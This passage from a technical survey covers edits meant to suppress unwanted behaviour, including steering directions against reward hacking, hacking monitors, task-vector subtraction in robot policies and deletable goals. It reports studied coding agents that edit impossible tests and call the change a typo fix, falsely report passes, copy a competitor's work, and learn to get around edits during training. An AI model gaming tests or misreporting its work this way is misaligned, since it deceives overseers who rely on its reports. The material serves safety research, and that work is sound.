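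The direction $u$ also affects honesty in fiction. The team asked the model for short stories in which the main character has a strong reason to lie in answer to a question. Adding $u$ made the characters lie more often, and subtracting it made them lie less often, though the effect was smaller. So $u$ seems to represent something broader than cheating on tests, which helps it transfer but gives the edit poor locality.

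### When a high reading leads to a hack

A gated edit depends on its monitoring score, but a high score doesn't always mean that a hack is coming. Wilhelm and Kao (2026) studied this in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, using a text-based household game to which they added ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming to have finished. They fine-tuned language models on different mixtures of harmless and reward-hacking examples, then used a small classifier to turn each model's sparse-autoencoder features into a hacking score between 0 and 1.

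The Qwen model trained only on hacking examples had the highest average score, 0.97, but chose the easy grader in just 1.0% of steps. The model trained on an even mixture averaged 0.89 and chose the easy grader in 22.5% of steps. The paper also gives the second model an overall exploit rate of 45.0%, which seems to count the same actions twice. A gate with a threshold of 0.9 would be open most of the time for the first model, even though it rarely chose the easy grader.

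Wilhelm and Kao therefore tried to predict whether an agent's next step would be bad by combining the hacking score with the model's uncertainty about its next word and with context, such as the agent's previous action and which ways to cheat were available. If an operator flagged the riskiest 20% of steps, the score alone would catch 19.7% of bad actions, no better than flagging at random, and the full combination would catch 30.6%. For explicit cheating, the score alone would catch 67.9% and the combination 60.3%. Context clearly helped to predict bad actions in general, many of which were just mistakes. The evidence is weaker for cheating itself, although adding uncertainty to the score did improve the overall ranking of risky steps.

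Wilhelm and Kao also subtracted a hacking direction, either at every step or only when a score passed a threshold. Subtracting it at every step most reduced the points that agents earned without real success, by 2.0 in one mixed model and 2.2 in another. Subtracting it only above the threshold had uneven effects. These results come from selected models with deliberately trained hacking tendencies, and a fall in unearned points doesn't show that the agents did more of their household tasks. Wilhelm and Kao present the steering as a test of whether the direction matters, not as a finished safeguard.

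### Lowering "task badness"

The directions described so far came from examples of hacking. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead built one from 1,774 short stories written by language models. In each story, an everyday task, such as tuning a piano or repairing a leak, was going well or badly. The stories could not name emotions or state outright how the task was going. The "task badness" direction is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story.

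In Qwen3.6-27B, the projection on this direction rose when a message reported more failed attempts, up to about ten. It did not rise when another number in the message, the duration of the test run, increased. On an impossible coding task, the projection climbed from 3.8% to 6.1% of the size of the activation vector over the ten turns before the agent first edited a test. After that edit, it fell to 0.8%, close to its level on a solvable task. In runs where the agent failed without cheating, it stayed high to the end.

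Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues then added or subtracted the direction, with strength $\alpha$ measured as a fraction of the activation vector's size. They tested this on one task where the unedited agent almost always cheated and another where it cheated less than half the time.

| Task | Strength $\alpha$ | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 97% |
| First | −0.125 | 83% |
| First | −0.25 | 39% |
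| First | −0.375 | 10% |
| First | −0.5 | 0% |
| Second | 0 | 41% |
| Second | +0.125 | 75% |
| Second | +0.25 | 87% |

The absence of cheating at −0.5 is misleading. In 13 of 20 runs at that strength, the agent repeatedly reported that a test had passed, even right after a message that it had failed. An agent that mistakes a failure for a pass has no reason to cheat. In honest runs, the share of its replies to a rejection that pointed out the contradiction in the tests fell from 99% at −0.25 to 10% at −0.5. At positive strengths above 0.25, some replies ran on until they timed out. The team therefore regards 0.25 in either direction as the limit for steering without impairing the agent.

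Testing the agent on ordinary retained tasks would have missed most of this damage. At −0.5, the agent still solved the solvable version of the same task in 20 of 20 runs, because believing that a test has passed does no harm when the test has actually passed. Scores on two standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by only 5.8 and 3.7 percentage points. To detect the problem, an engineer needs a task that the agent can do well only if it recognises its own failures.

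### Persistence, mood and the intention to cheat

Within the safe range, the edit changed how long the agent kept trying honest fixes, but the agent still recognised that the tests were impossible. At −0.25, in the runs without cheating, the agent kept submitting honest fixes until it reached the limit. At +0.25, it identified the contradiction just as often but cheated sooner and mentioned frustration more often in its replies. It still cheated by editing the test and described the change as correcting a typo.

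Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split the direction into two perpendicular components to find out which part reduces cheating. The "mood" component lies in the span of 53 emotion directions, and the "task" component is the remainder. On the first task, steering at −0.25 reduced cheating from 97% to 33% with the mood component and to 70% with the task component. A direction for desperation reduced it to 64%, one for task impossibility to 80%, and one for nostalgia, an unrelated emotion, to 83%. A random direction had no effect.

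The experiment compared the mood and task components after rescaling them to the same length, but mood accounts for only 34% of the original vector's squared length. In the full vector at −0.25, the mood component has a strength of only about $0.25\sqrt{0.34}\approx0.15$, and the task component about $0.20$. The experiment therefore shows that mood is more potent at equal strength, but not how much each component contributes to the full edit. "Mood" is a label for directions taken from stories about emotions, and implies nothing about whether the model has experiences.

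On this reading, the edit weakens a pressure that makes cheating more likely but doesn't affect any plan to cheat. The edited agent still has the goal of passing the tests, but it keeps to permitted means for longer. This is useful, though ideally the agent would report that the task can't be done.

Results from other models complicate this account. Subtracting task badness also reduced cheating in GPT-OSS-20B, from 18.7% to 4.0% on problems with a forbidden answer function, and in Gemma-4-31B, from 42% to 20% on an impossible task. But steering made no difference in a simulated business assignment where Gemma could copy a competitor's work. The instructions left it unclear whether the agent was allowed to open the competitor's file, and Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues infer that task badness drives cheating only when the model knows it is breaking a rule. This is compatible with the persistence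 account, because pressure could lead an agent to break a rule knowingly. A simpler explanation for the lack of effect is that most of the cheating runs opened the file after at most one rejection, so little failure had accumulated for the edit to counteract.

Reward hacking therefore probably involves more than one tendency. Cheating after many failures looks like a reaction, while opening the file almost at once looks more like a habit or a misunderstanding of the rules. The evidence for a reaction is strongest in Qwen, but the main steering figures there come from one task in each direction, at strengths about ten times the natural rise before a hack. In addition, 73% of the Qwen runs that never cheated reached, at some point, the level at which other runs cheated. A monitor should therefore track the rise within a run instead of using a fixed level. The rise was greater in a cheating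 run than in an honest one about 77% of the time.

### Whether further training moves the direction

A stored direction is useful only while it still represents the same concept. Wu and Tang built directions representing shortcut-taking, deception and awareness of being evaluated, each from 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. They computed the directions in each model before reinforcement learning, after ordinary reinforcement learning, and after training in which the model could cheat. The cosine similarity between the earlier and later directions was at least 0.99 in every case.

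In pairs of one hacking and one honest rollout, the hacking rollout still scored higher on the shortcut direction about 97% of the time, compared with 51% to 57% for directions such as verbosity or formality. An engineer could therefore compute such a direction once and keep using it to monitor later versions of a model.

However, these are general concepts in two models with three and four billion weights. A direction taken from an agent's hacking runs, like $u$, might change more. The average shortcut score also rose as hacking spread, so a threshold set before training could be wrong afterwards even though the direction hardly changed.

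Models can also learn to get around an edit during training. In another experiment, Wu and Tang capped the shortcut component at zero while the models generated their attempts during reinforcement learning. After training, the models still hacked in 72.3% and 53.4% of cases, compared with 99.9% and 78.9% without the edit. Wu and Tang suggest that the models could still learn another way to produce the same behaviour because their weights were free to change. This might also happen in a deployed agent that keeps learning with the edit in place, but not in one with fixed weights. When Wu and Tang instead used the shortcut score to penalise rewards during training, hacking fell to 24.9% and 15.1%.

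### Weaker refusals and broader misbehaviour

Steering may make a language model more willing to help with harmful requests even if it still solves as many coding problems as before. Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, added a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown, to Qwen2.5-7B. A safety engineer might well want to strengthen this trait, but the share of harmful requests that the model carried out rose from 28.7% to 45.0%. In a separate test, steering for refusal cut compliance with harmful requests from 32.5% to 14.1%, but it also cut full compliance with harmless ones from 56.3% to 38.4%.

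Simply removing the refusal direction from the corrigibility vector did not fully restore safety in this model. Aravindan and colleagues therefore search for a replacement vector $v$ of the same length as the original $v_A$. They want it to act like $v_A$ on useful prompts $x$ and like no edit at all on harmful prompts $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}(v)=\lVert z^{v}(x)-z^{v_A}(x)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert z^{v}(y)-z^{0}(y)\rVert^2.$$

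Here $z$ is the vector of activations in a later layer at the last token, the superscript indicates which vector is used, and $\lambda$ balances the two aims. The search takes minutes, needs 32 prompts of each kind and doesn't change the model's weights. It brought harmful compliance back to about the unsteered level while preserving the corrigibility effect. A version of the method applied to the refusal vector raised full compliance with harmless requests to 61.3%, but compliance with harmful ones rose back to 27.5%, which undid most of the safety gain. The repair also works only for side effects the engineer already knows about and can illustrate with prompts.

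Some steering vectors cause misbehaviour far outside the domain they came from. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code and computed the average change in its activations. On two safety benchmarks unrelated to code, adding this change to the original model's activations raised the rate of coherent harmful answers from 0% to 23.3% and from 0% to 35.3%. Both rates were higher than the fine-tuned model's. Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code had no comparable effect.

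Cao and colleagues' result shows that a narrow set of examples can produce a vector with very broad effects, as the lying characters in Meek and colleagues' stories also suggest. Engineers should therefore test a hacking vector on unrelated requests before they deploy it. The result doesn't show that subtracting a vector to suppress hacking is dangerous, because Cao and colleagues added a vector made from bad behaviour.

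The experiments also show that a harm score can look reassuring when few of the model's answers are coherent. In one series, harmful answers rose from 0.3% at a strength of 1 to 37.4% at 2.5, then fell to 0% at 5, where only 4 of 313 answers were coherent enough to count.

### Predicting when steering will work

Even a well-made vector fails on some inputs. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steered three small language models towards 150 concepts, such as using emojis or asking a clarifying question, on 50 prompts and at many strengths. A language model labelled each of the 1.4 million answers as under-steered, successful or over-steered (no longer addressing the prompt coherently). Averaged over all strengths, only 11% to 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and how the team built the vector. Success rose with strength and then fell, and the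 best range of strengths differed greatly between concepts and less so between prompts.

Fan and colleagues found that the outcome is often predictable after a few tokens. They generate the start of an answer with the vector on, then run the same tokens through the model with it off. For each layer $l$ and token $t$, they compare the steered activations $\tilde h$ with the unsteered ones $h$. One of the most informative measurements is

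$$\cos\big(\tilde h_t^{\,l}-h_t^{\,l},\;v\big),$$

which shows how closely the change at that point still follows the steering vector $v$. A classifier combines many such measurements, and more than three quarters of its predictive information comes from the first two tokens.

For vectors made from differences between averages, the classifier scored about 0.72 out of 1 on concepts it had not seen in training, on a measure that weights the three outcomes equally. It correctly identified 87% to 93% of over-steered answers but misclassified 20% to 37% of successful ones as under-steered. An operator could therefore rely on it more to avoid breaking the model than to confirm that an edit has worked. The classifier also reduces the amount of text needed to find a good strength. Fan and colleagues fully generated answers only at the 20 most promising strengths, and achieved about 98% of the success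 of an exhaustive search with about 11% of the text.

Nobody has shown that this works for reward hacking. The concepts tested were mostly about style, format and persona in single answers, and it is usually clear early in an answer whether it will contain emojis. But a coding agent may work honestly for dozens of turns before it touches a test, so the operator would probably have to repeat the prediction throughout the run.

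## Subtracting a skill from the weights

Subtracting a task vector changes the agent's weights only once, whereas steering needs a program that stays attached to the agent while it runs. In the most thorough test on a robot policy, subtraction stopped seven of the ten targeted skills, but it always damaged other skills too.

### From an expert to an edit

To compute a task vector, which records how training on one task changes a model's weights, an engineer starts from a base model with weights $\theta_{\text{base}}$ and trains a copy on skill $i$ alone, which produces an expert with weights $\theta_{\text{exp},i}$. The task vector and the edit are

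$$\tau_i=\theta_{\text{exp},i}-\theta_{\text{base}},\qquad \theta'=\theta-\alpha\,\tau_i,$$

where $\theta$ holds the weights of the deployed policy, which has many skills, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose the expert's training raised one weight from 0.20 to 0.23, and the same weight is 0.25 in the deployed policy. With $\alpha=1$, the edit lowers it to 0.22.

If the deployed policy were the base model plus one task vector per skill, subtracting the vector for skill $i$ would leave the base model plus the vectors for the other skills. But a policy that learns ten skills together may store drawer opening quite differently from an expert trained only to open drawers, so the subtraction has to be tested to see whether it works.

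Ilharco and colleagues introduced task vectors in 2023 and found that subtracting them works well on image classifiers. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026), subtraction at full strength lowered accuracy by 35.2 percentage points on the target task and by 4.5 and 6.7 points on two retained tasks. Beyond that strength, accuracy on all three tasks fell together.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, tested the method on robot policies. The subtraction took less than a second and needed no data or gradient steps, but it requires an expert already trained on the skill. Each of their experts took 10,000 training steps and 6 to 18 hours, so a set for ten skills would take 60 to 180 hours and need demonstrations of every skill. Subtracting a ready-made vector from training on many tasks instead damages the policy broadly. Engineers might avoid some of this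 work by reusing vectors from another model, as in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*. For the same amount of removal, though, a borrowed vector did about twice as much damage to retained tasks as one from the edited model.

### Ten skills and three outcomes

Wang and colleagues mainly used MergeVLA, a robot policy with about 1.4 billion weights, and the ten tasks of the LIBERO-Goal suite. They subtracted each skill's vector separately at $\alpha=1$ and ran each edited policy 20 times on each of the ten tasks. They counted a target as suppressed if its success rate fell to 20% or less. If average success on the other nine tasks was still at least 40%, they counted the edit as separating the target from the retained tasks.

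| Skill subtracted | Success on it, before and after | Mean retention, other nine tasks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 95% → 0% | 44% | Separation |
| Put the wine bottle on the cabinet | 100% → 0% | 64% | Separation |
| Open the top drawer and put the bowl inside | 95% → 5% | 51% | Separation |
| Push the plate to the front of the stove | 100% → 0% | 65% | Separation |
| Put the cream cheese in the bowl | 100% → 15% | 64% | Separation |
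| Put the bowl on the stove | 100% → 100% | 44% | Resistant |
| Put the bowl on the cabinet | 100% → 30% | 10% | Resistant |
| Turn on the stove | 100% → 100% | 37% | Resistant |
| Put the bowl on the plate | 100% → 0% | 0% | Collapse |
| Put the wine bottle on the rack | 95% → 0% | 0% | Collapse |

Even the five edits in the separation group were not very local. Each reduced success on at least one retained task to 5% or less of its former rate. With a threshold of 45% instead of 40%, the middle-drawer edit would count as a collapse.

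The edit still impaired other skills in the three "resistant" cases. Wang and colleagues describe success on the retained tasks as high in these cases, but by their own figures retention was only 44%, 10% and 37%. When an engineer subtracts the vector for turning on the stove, the robot still turns on the stove every time but loses much of its ability to do other tasks.

Where suppression worked, it did not depend on the exact wording of the instruction. When the researchers rephrased the request in three ways, the unedited policy opened the middle drawer in 80% to 95% of rollouts, and the edited policy never opened it. But the edit doesn't erase the skill. Adding the vector back in 32-bit arithmetic restores the original weights exactly, and a short round of fine-tuning brought back most of the drawer skill.

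### Choosing the strength

For each skill in the separation group, Wang and colleagues tried several values of $\alpha$ and chose the smallest that reduced success on the target to zero. For the middle drawer, raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.7 cut success from 60% to 0%, while average success on three retained tasks fell only from 83% to 75%. At $\alpha=1$, success on the retained tasks was down to 38%, and at 1.5 the robot could do nothing. They chose 0.75 for this skill, 1 for three others and 1.25 for the cream cheese. With these settings, success on all five targets stayed at 0% from fresh starting states, but mean retention was 52%, ranging from 78% for the middle drawer to 4% for the cream cheese.

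A stronger subtraction does not solve the problem of resistant skills. At $\alpha=1.25$, the robot still put the bowl on the stove in half of its rollouts. It stopped only at $\alpha=1.5$, where every other edit also reduced its target skill's success rate to zero and the edits damaged performance generally.

*Escaping Optimization Stagnation* describes the usual standard for image models as removing as much of the target as possible while keeping at least 95% of performance on a retained task. The best MergeVLA edit at $\alpha=1$ kept 65%. Part of the gap comes from the different amounts of removal needed in the two fields. At half strength, the image edits in *Platonic Task Arithmetic* lowered performance by 23.0 points on the target and by 1.0 and 1.7 points on the retained tasks. MergeVLA did about as well at $\alpha=0.5$ on the wine-bottle skill, where success fell by 25 points with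 almost no loss on three retained tasks. But a robot that still does a forbidden task three times out of four is of little use, and most of the damage to retained tasks comes from lowering success the rest of the way.

Choosing a good $\alpha$ also takes rollouts of the target task and the retained tasks in a simulator or on a robot, although the edit itself needs no data.

### Other changes of the same size

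The middle-drawer vector has a length of about 83, compared with about 1,937 for the policy's weights. In a first round with four skills, Wang and colleagues tested whether a change of this size would disrupt the robot whatever its direction. They changed the weights by the same amount in a random direction. Success at opening the middle drawer fell from 100% to 75%, whereas subtracting the task vector brought it to zero. Across all four skills, the random change lowered success by an average of 25 percentage points.

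So the direction of the change matters, but more for some skills than for others. The random change cut success on the top-drawer task from 95% to 40%. That task seems sensitive to almost any change in the weights, which probably explains some of its drop in success when the researchers subtracted other skills.

When the middle-drawer vector was added instead of subtracted, the robot opened the drawer in 50% of rollouts and put the bowl on the stove in 90%, compared with 0% and 100% after subtraction. The two edits were the same size, so the direction of the change seems to matter too. Surprisingly, adding more of the skill's own vector still harmed the skill. Joint training may have already brought the policy close to the best point in that vector's direction.

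How well subtraction works also depends on the expert's training. Wang and colleagues trained the middle-drawer expert three times with the same settings, and subtracting the resulting vectors at $\alpha=1$ left success at 0%, 70% and 5%. They also varied the rank of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. The vectors from the rank-32 and rank-64 experts suppressed the skill. The rank-16 expert's vector was the longest of the three, measured by its LoRA weights, but left success at 95%. The table of ten skills uses one expert per skill, so subtracting a different expert's vector might have suppressed a skill that appears resistant there.

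### Which weights carry the effect

Most of the effect comes from the part of the network that processes images and text. When Wang and colleagues subtracted only that part of the middle-drawer vector, success on the drawer still fell to zero, and average success on three retained tasks was 70%, compared with 38% when they subtracted the whole vector. Subtracting only the part that generates movements left success on the drawer at 80%. In π0.5 too, editing only the image-and-text part stopped the target skill, while editing only the movement part had no effect on it. An engineer should therefore probably leave the movement part unedited. Its task vectors also overlap much more between skills, presumably because different skills use the same basic movements.

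Narrowing the edit further, to a single band of layers, did not suppress the skills. The researchers divided the 24 layers in the language part of MergeVLA into early, middle and late bands. For three skills, subtracting the vector in one band left success between 80% and 100%, while subtracting it in all layers reduced success to zero.

This could mean that the network spreads each skill over all its layers, but it could also mean that the edits were too weak. If the vector's length is spread evenly over the three bands, each band contains $1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$ of it. Subtracting the full vector at $\alpha=0.5$, a change of roughly that size, left success at 80% for the wine bottle and 95% for pushing the plate, much like the single-band edits. However, it lowered success for the middle drawer to 55%, which no single-band edit did. Wang and colleagues have not yet tested single bands at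 a matching strength, and they do not claim that the skills are distributed.

### Removing several skills at once

To remove a set $\mathcal S$ of $k$ skills, one can subtract the sum of their vectors:

$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\sum_{i\in\mathcal S}\tau_i,\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

The vectors are nearly perpendicular and of similar length, so the sum is about $\sqrt k$ times as long as one of them. Dividing by $\sqrt k$ keeps the total change in the weights about the same size for any $k$.

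Removing more than one skill still damaged the skills that were meant to be kept. Removing the middle-drawer and wine-bottle skills cut success to 0% on both target tasks and to an average of 10% on the retained tasks. With three or more skills removed, the robot could not do any task. Subtracting the drawer and wine-bottle vectors one after the other at full strength also made the robot fail all four tasks tested. One of these was putting the bowl on the stove, which had a 100% success rate after only the drawer skill was removed.

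Wang and colleagues then tried to keep the vectors from interfering by removing from each its component along the other, or along the vectors of skills to keep. At $\alpha=1$ the policy still collapsed. At $\alpha=0.5$ it put the bowl on the stove every time, but it also did the two forbidden tasks in 15% to 40% of rollouts.

Other experiments also suggest that engineers can't freely add and remove task vectors as separate parts. Adding the middle-drawer vector to the base model produced a policy that opened the drawer 95% of the time. Adding the average of that vector and the one for putting the bowl on the stove produced a policy that could do neither task. Averaging halves each vector, which may have made both too weak, but two standard methods for merging task vectors failed in the same way.

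### Other tasks and other models

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on the three other LIBERO suites and on two other policies, again at $\alpha=1$. One OpenVLA skill, at which the unedited policy almost always failed, counts only toward the table's average for retained tasks.

| Policy and suite | Targets suppressed | Edits with separation | Mean success, retained tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
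| MergeVLA, Goal | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 37.7% |
| MergeVLA, Spatial | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 61.7% |
| MergeVLA, Object | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 5.8% |
| MergeVLA, long tasks | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 11.7% |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 50.8% |
| π0.5, Goal | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 54.6% |
| π0.5, long tasks | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3.3% |

The method separated skills only in the Goal suite. The Spatial average looks good because two of the four edits there did almost nothing, even to their targets. The one that suppressed its target also stopped all the other tasks. In the Object suite, every task involves picking up an item and putting it in a basket, and the long tasks share many steps. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that skills that use the same movements are hard to separate, and the π0.5 results fit this hypothesis. Subtracting the wine-bottle vector cut the robot's success at putting the bowl on the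 plate to 0% and on the stove to 10%. The robot still turned on the stove in 80% of rollouts, and that is the only one of these skills that does not involve picking something up.

OpenVLA retained its skills better than its 50.8% average suggests. The unedited policy was weaker and succeeded at one of the four tasks in only 10% of rollouts. Excluding that skill, average success on retained tasks fell from 77% before the edits to 68% after, a better result than MergeVLA's, though based on only ten rollouts per combination.

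A skill that is hard to remove from one policy may be easy to remove from another. Subtraction removed two skills from π0.5 that had resisted removal in MergeVLA, putting the bowl on the stove and turning on the stove, and average success on retained tasks stayed above 55%. Removing "put the bowl on the plate" made MergeVLA collapse but left π0.5 with 68% success on its other tasks. Removing the wine bottle skill, however, preserved more of the other skills in MergeVLA than in π0.5. The π0.5 experts were also trained differently, with updates to most of the network, so the difference between policies may not fully explain these results. Either way, an engineer would have to test each skill again in every new policy.

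### Predicting the damage

The task vectors are nearly perpendicular, but this does not ensure that subtracting one leaves the other skills intact. Over all pairs of the ten Goal skills, the cosine between vectors averages 0.011 in the image-and-text part. On a four-skill sample, the averages for the four suites are almost the same, at 0.013 to 0.014, while success on retained tasks ranges from 5.8% to 61.7%. Within the Goal suite, a pair's cosine also had almost no correlation with the damage that subtracting one skill did to the other.

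A simple approximation explains why. For a small edit, the change in the policy's output on task $j$ is about

$$f_j(\theta-\alpha\tau_i)-f_j(\theta)\approx-\alpha\,J_j\,\tau_i,$$

where $J_j$ records how sensitive the output on task $j$ is to each weight. The cosine compares $\tau_i$ with $\tau_j$, but the damage depends on $J_j\tau_i$, which can be large even when the vectors are perpendicular. Two directions in a space of over a billion dimensions are also usually close to perpendicular, so a cosine near zero says little about whether two skills share anything.

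*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) trains image-model experts so that their task vectors overlap less. In one model, this lowered accuracy on the target task by a further 10.18 points without harming the retained task. This finding is compatible with the robot results because the image vectors overlapped noticeably to begin with, whereas cosines in the robot policy ranged only from 0.003 to 0.018. The robot results show that nearly perpendicular vectors do not guarantee locality, but they can't show whether reducing a large overlap would help.

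Wang and colleagues also tried a quick test that needs some demonstrations but no rollouts. They subtracted a small fraction of the vector, measured how much the network's activations changed on inputs from the target skill, and divided by the average change on inputs from other skills. A high ratio should mean the target is easy to suppress. Across the ten Goal skills, the ratio ranked suppressibility fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. But in the Spatial suite, the only suppressible skill had the lowest ratio, and the ratio did not predict the two collapses.

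### Comparison with training the skill away

On the middle-drawer task, Wang and colleagues compared subtraction with three methods that use gradient steps and with retraining the policy without that task. Gradient ascent, which they call NegGrad, trains the policy to imitate demonstrations of the target task less well. NegGrad+ and Gradient-Difference also train it on the tasks to keep. They tested all the methods from the same starting states and with the same nine retained tasks.

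| Method | Target | Mean success, retained tasks | Worst retained task | Needed at removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 20/20 | 93.3% | 85% | – |
| Subtraction, $\alpha=0.75$ | 0/20 | 73.9% | 35% | Nothing, given an expert |
| Plain gradient ascent | 0/20 | 0.0% | 0% | Target data, gradient steps |
| NegGrad+ | 0/20 | 66.1% | 0% | Target and retained data, gradient steps |
| Gradient-Difference | 0/20 | 88.3% | 35% | Target and retained data, gradient steps |
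| Retraining without the target | 0/20 | 95.6% | 85% | A full training run |

Subtraction did better than NegGrad+ and worse than Gradient-Difference. It lowered success on four tasks and left the other five about the same. The top-drawer task was worst affected, with success falling from 17 of 20 rollouts to 7. It also fell to 7 with Gradient-Difference, perhaps because opening one drawer is much like opening another. But the retrained policy succeeded in 18, so a policy can lose one of these skills and keep the other.

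This comparison covers one target and one training run per method, and subtraction retained more on this target than on any of the other four in the separation group. The column on what each method needs also favours subtraction, because the expert was trained beforehand. That training took 10,000 steps, while the gradient methods took 2,000. An engineer who has no expert and wants to remove one skill would therefore do better with Gradient-Difference, if data for the retained tasks are available. Subtraction makes more sense for an operator who trained the experts in advance and needs to remove a skill immediately, or who no longer has data for the other tasks.

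### Training-based removal on other tasks

Other training methods introduced in 2026 preserve more of a policy's other skills than subtraction does, though they were tested on different policies and tasks. Liu and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements, to hold the robot still during forbidden tasks. On the three forbidden LIBERO-Goal tasks, success from normal starting states fell to 0%, while success on the retained tasks fell only from 94.4% to 93.7%. The training took only 300 updates, but it needs demonstrations of both the forbidden and the retained tasks. When they left demonstrations of the retained tasks out of training in two other suites, success on those tasks fell to zero.

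Subtraction also doesn't let an operator choose what the robot does instead of the forbidden task. Liu and colleagues specify a replacement and use their method only on tasks where holding still is a suitable response.

Gradient-Difference did much worse in their experiments, with 45.2% success on the retained Goal tasks. They stopped it after 300 updates, when success on retained tasks in the Spatial and Object suites was still rising steeply. The longer training in the middle-drawer comparison probably explains part of the difference between 45.2% and 88.3%, although the policies differ too.

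Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Uncloning*, remove an unwanted way of doing a task and keep the task itself. For example, a robot that has learned to hand over a knife either handle-first or blade-first should stop doing it blade-first. They train a temporary classifier to recognise each way, or mode, from the policy's internal features or planned actions. They then adjust the policy's weights to minimise

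$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{\text{wanted}}\big[\mathcal L_{\text{imitate}}\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{\text{unwanted}}\Big[-\log\sum_{m\in S}q(m)\Big],$$

where $S$ is the set of acceptable modes, $q(m)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to mode $m$, and $\gamma$ sets the balance. Minimising the left-hand term preserves the wanted behaviour, and minimising the right-hand one moves unwanted examples towards an acceptable mode. They apply the latter only where the classifier gives the unwanted mode a probability below one half, because a robot already well into one way of doing the task can no longer switch smoothly.

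Wang, Lei and colleagues counted a rollout as a success only if the robot finished the task in an acceptable way. After fewer than 500 gradient steps, the success rate rose by an average of 44 percentage points across four simulated tasks. In Push-T, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, it rose from 50.0% to 98.3%, compared with 100% for a policy trained only on acceptable demonstrations. The method can also work without the original demonstrations. When the researchers used labelled rollouts of the policy itself, success in Push-T rose from 48.0% to 88.0%.

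These figures can't be ranked against the results of subtraction, because a robot edited to push the block from the other side keeps its skill, whereas subtraction is meant to remove a skill, such as opening a drawer the robot must never open. Redirecting an agent is more useful when the designers want the goal but object to the means, as with a coding agent that should pass its tests without editing them.

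## Agents whose goals are explicit and can be deleted

Subtracting a task vector harms other skills because nobody knows which weights serve only the unwanted skill. Some designs avoid having to find those weights by storing each goal as a separate number, list entry or rule. Deleting the goal is then easy, but the rest of the agent may not work well without it, and the goal may also be stored elsewhere in the agent.

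### One weight for each kind of reward

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, split the value of an action into a prediction of what will happen and a set of weights that say how much each outcome counts. They write the reward for a single step as $\phi\cdot w$. The vector $\phi$ lists what happened in that step, such as whether the mouse reached the cheese, and $w$ holds one weight per entry. Adding up the rewards over the future gives

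$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\psi^{\pi}(s,a)\cdot w,\qquad \psi^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb E^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{k}\phi_{t+k}\Big].$$

Each entry of $\psi$, the successor features, is the expected total of one kind of event if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later events count for less. An operator deletes a goal by setting its entry in $w$ to zero.

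For example, suppose the features are cheese and corner, and the mouse can go left or up.

| Action | $\psi$ (cheese, corner) | Value with $w=(1,1)$ | Value with $w=(0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (0.9, 0.1) | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Up | (0.2, 0.7) | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The mouse goes left towards the cheese when both weights are 1, but up towards the corner when the cheese weight is zero. Unlike a cheese vector, this edit is the same wherever the cheese is. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) describes the entries of $w$ as preferences, and Barreto and colleagues compare them to an animal's taste for food and water, which changes as it gets hungry or thirsty.

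This works only if someone has supplied features that separate the goals. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) notes that the method assumes the agent can observe the features during training. An agent can also learn its own features, but then no single entry may correspond to cheese, and the operator has to search for the goal again.

### Predictions that still assume the old goal

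Changing $w$ doesn't change $\psi$, which describes what happens if the agent keeps following the old policy. Suppose the old policy always turns back for the cheese, even after a step up. The successor features for going up might then be (0.8, 0.05) instead of (0.2, 0.7), because the mouse would rarely reach the corner. With $w=(0,1)$, left is worth 0.1 and up only 0.05, so the mouse still goes left towards the cheese, even though the cheese now has zero weight.

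Barreto and colleagues reduce this problem by storing the successor features of several policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$ and choosing the action that looks best under any of them:

$$\pi(s)\in\arg\max_a\,\max_i\;\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot w.$$

This is generalized policy improvement. If the library also contains a policy that heads for the corner, that policy's successor features assign a value of 0.7 to going up, and the mouse goes up. The agent can switch policies at every step, so it can do better than any single policy.

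They also prove a lower limit on performance. If every stored value is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, then

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)\;\ge\;\max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)-\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Under the new weights, the new policy therefore does at least as well as the best stored policy, apart from a penalty for errors. With $\gamma=0.99$, the penalty is $200\varepsilon$, so even small errors make the guarantee weak. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends such guarantees to rewards that the features can't express exactly.

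However, the best stored policy may be poor. If every policy in the library seeks cheese, the agent is guaranteed only to do at least as well at reaching the corner as a cheese-seeker does by chance. The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the agent still reaches the cheese. An engineer who expects to delete a goal later should therefore train some policies without it from the start. Barreto and colleagues designed the method to transfer skills to new tasks, and they did not present it as a way to remove goals.

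### Negating a task

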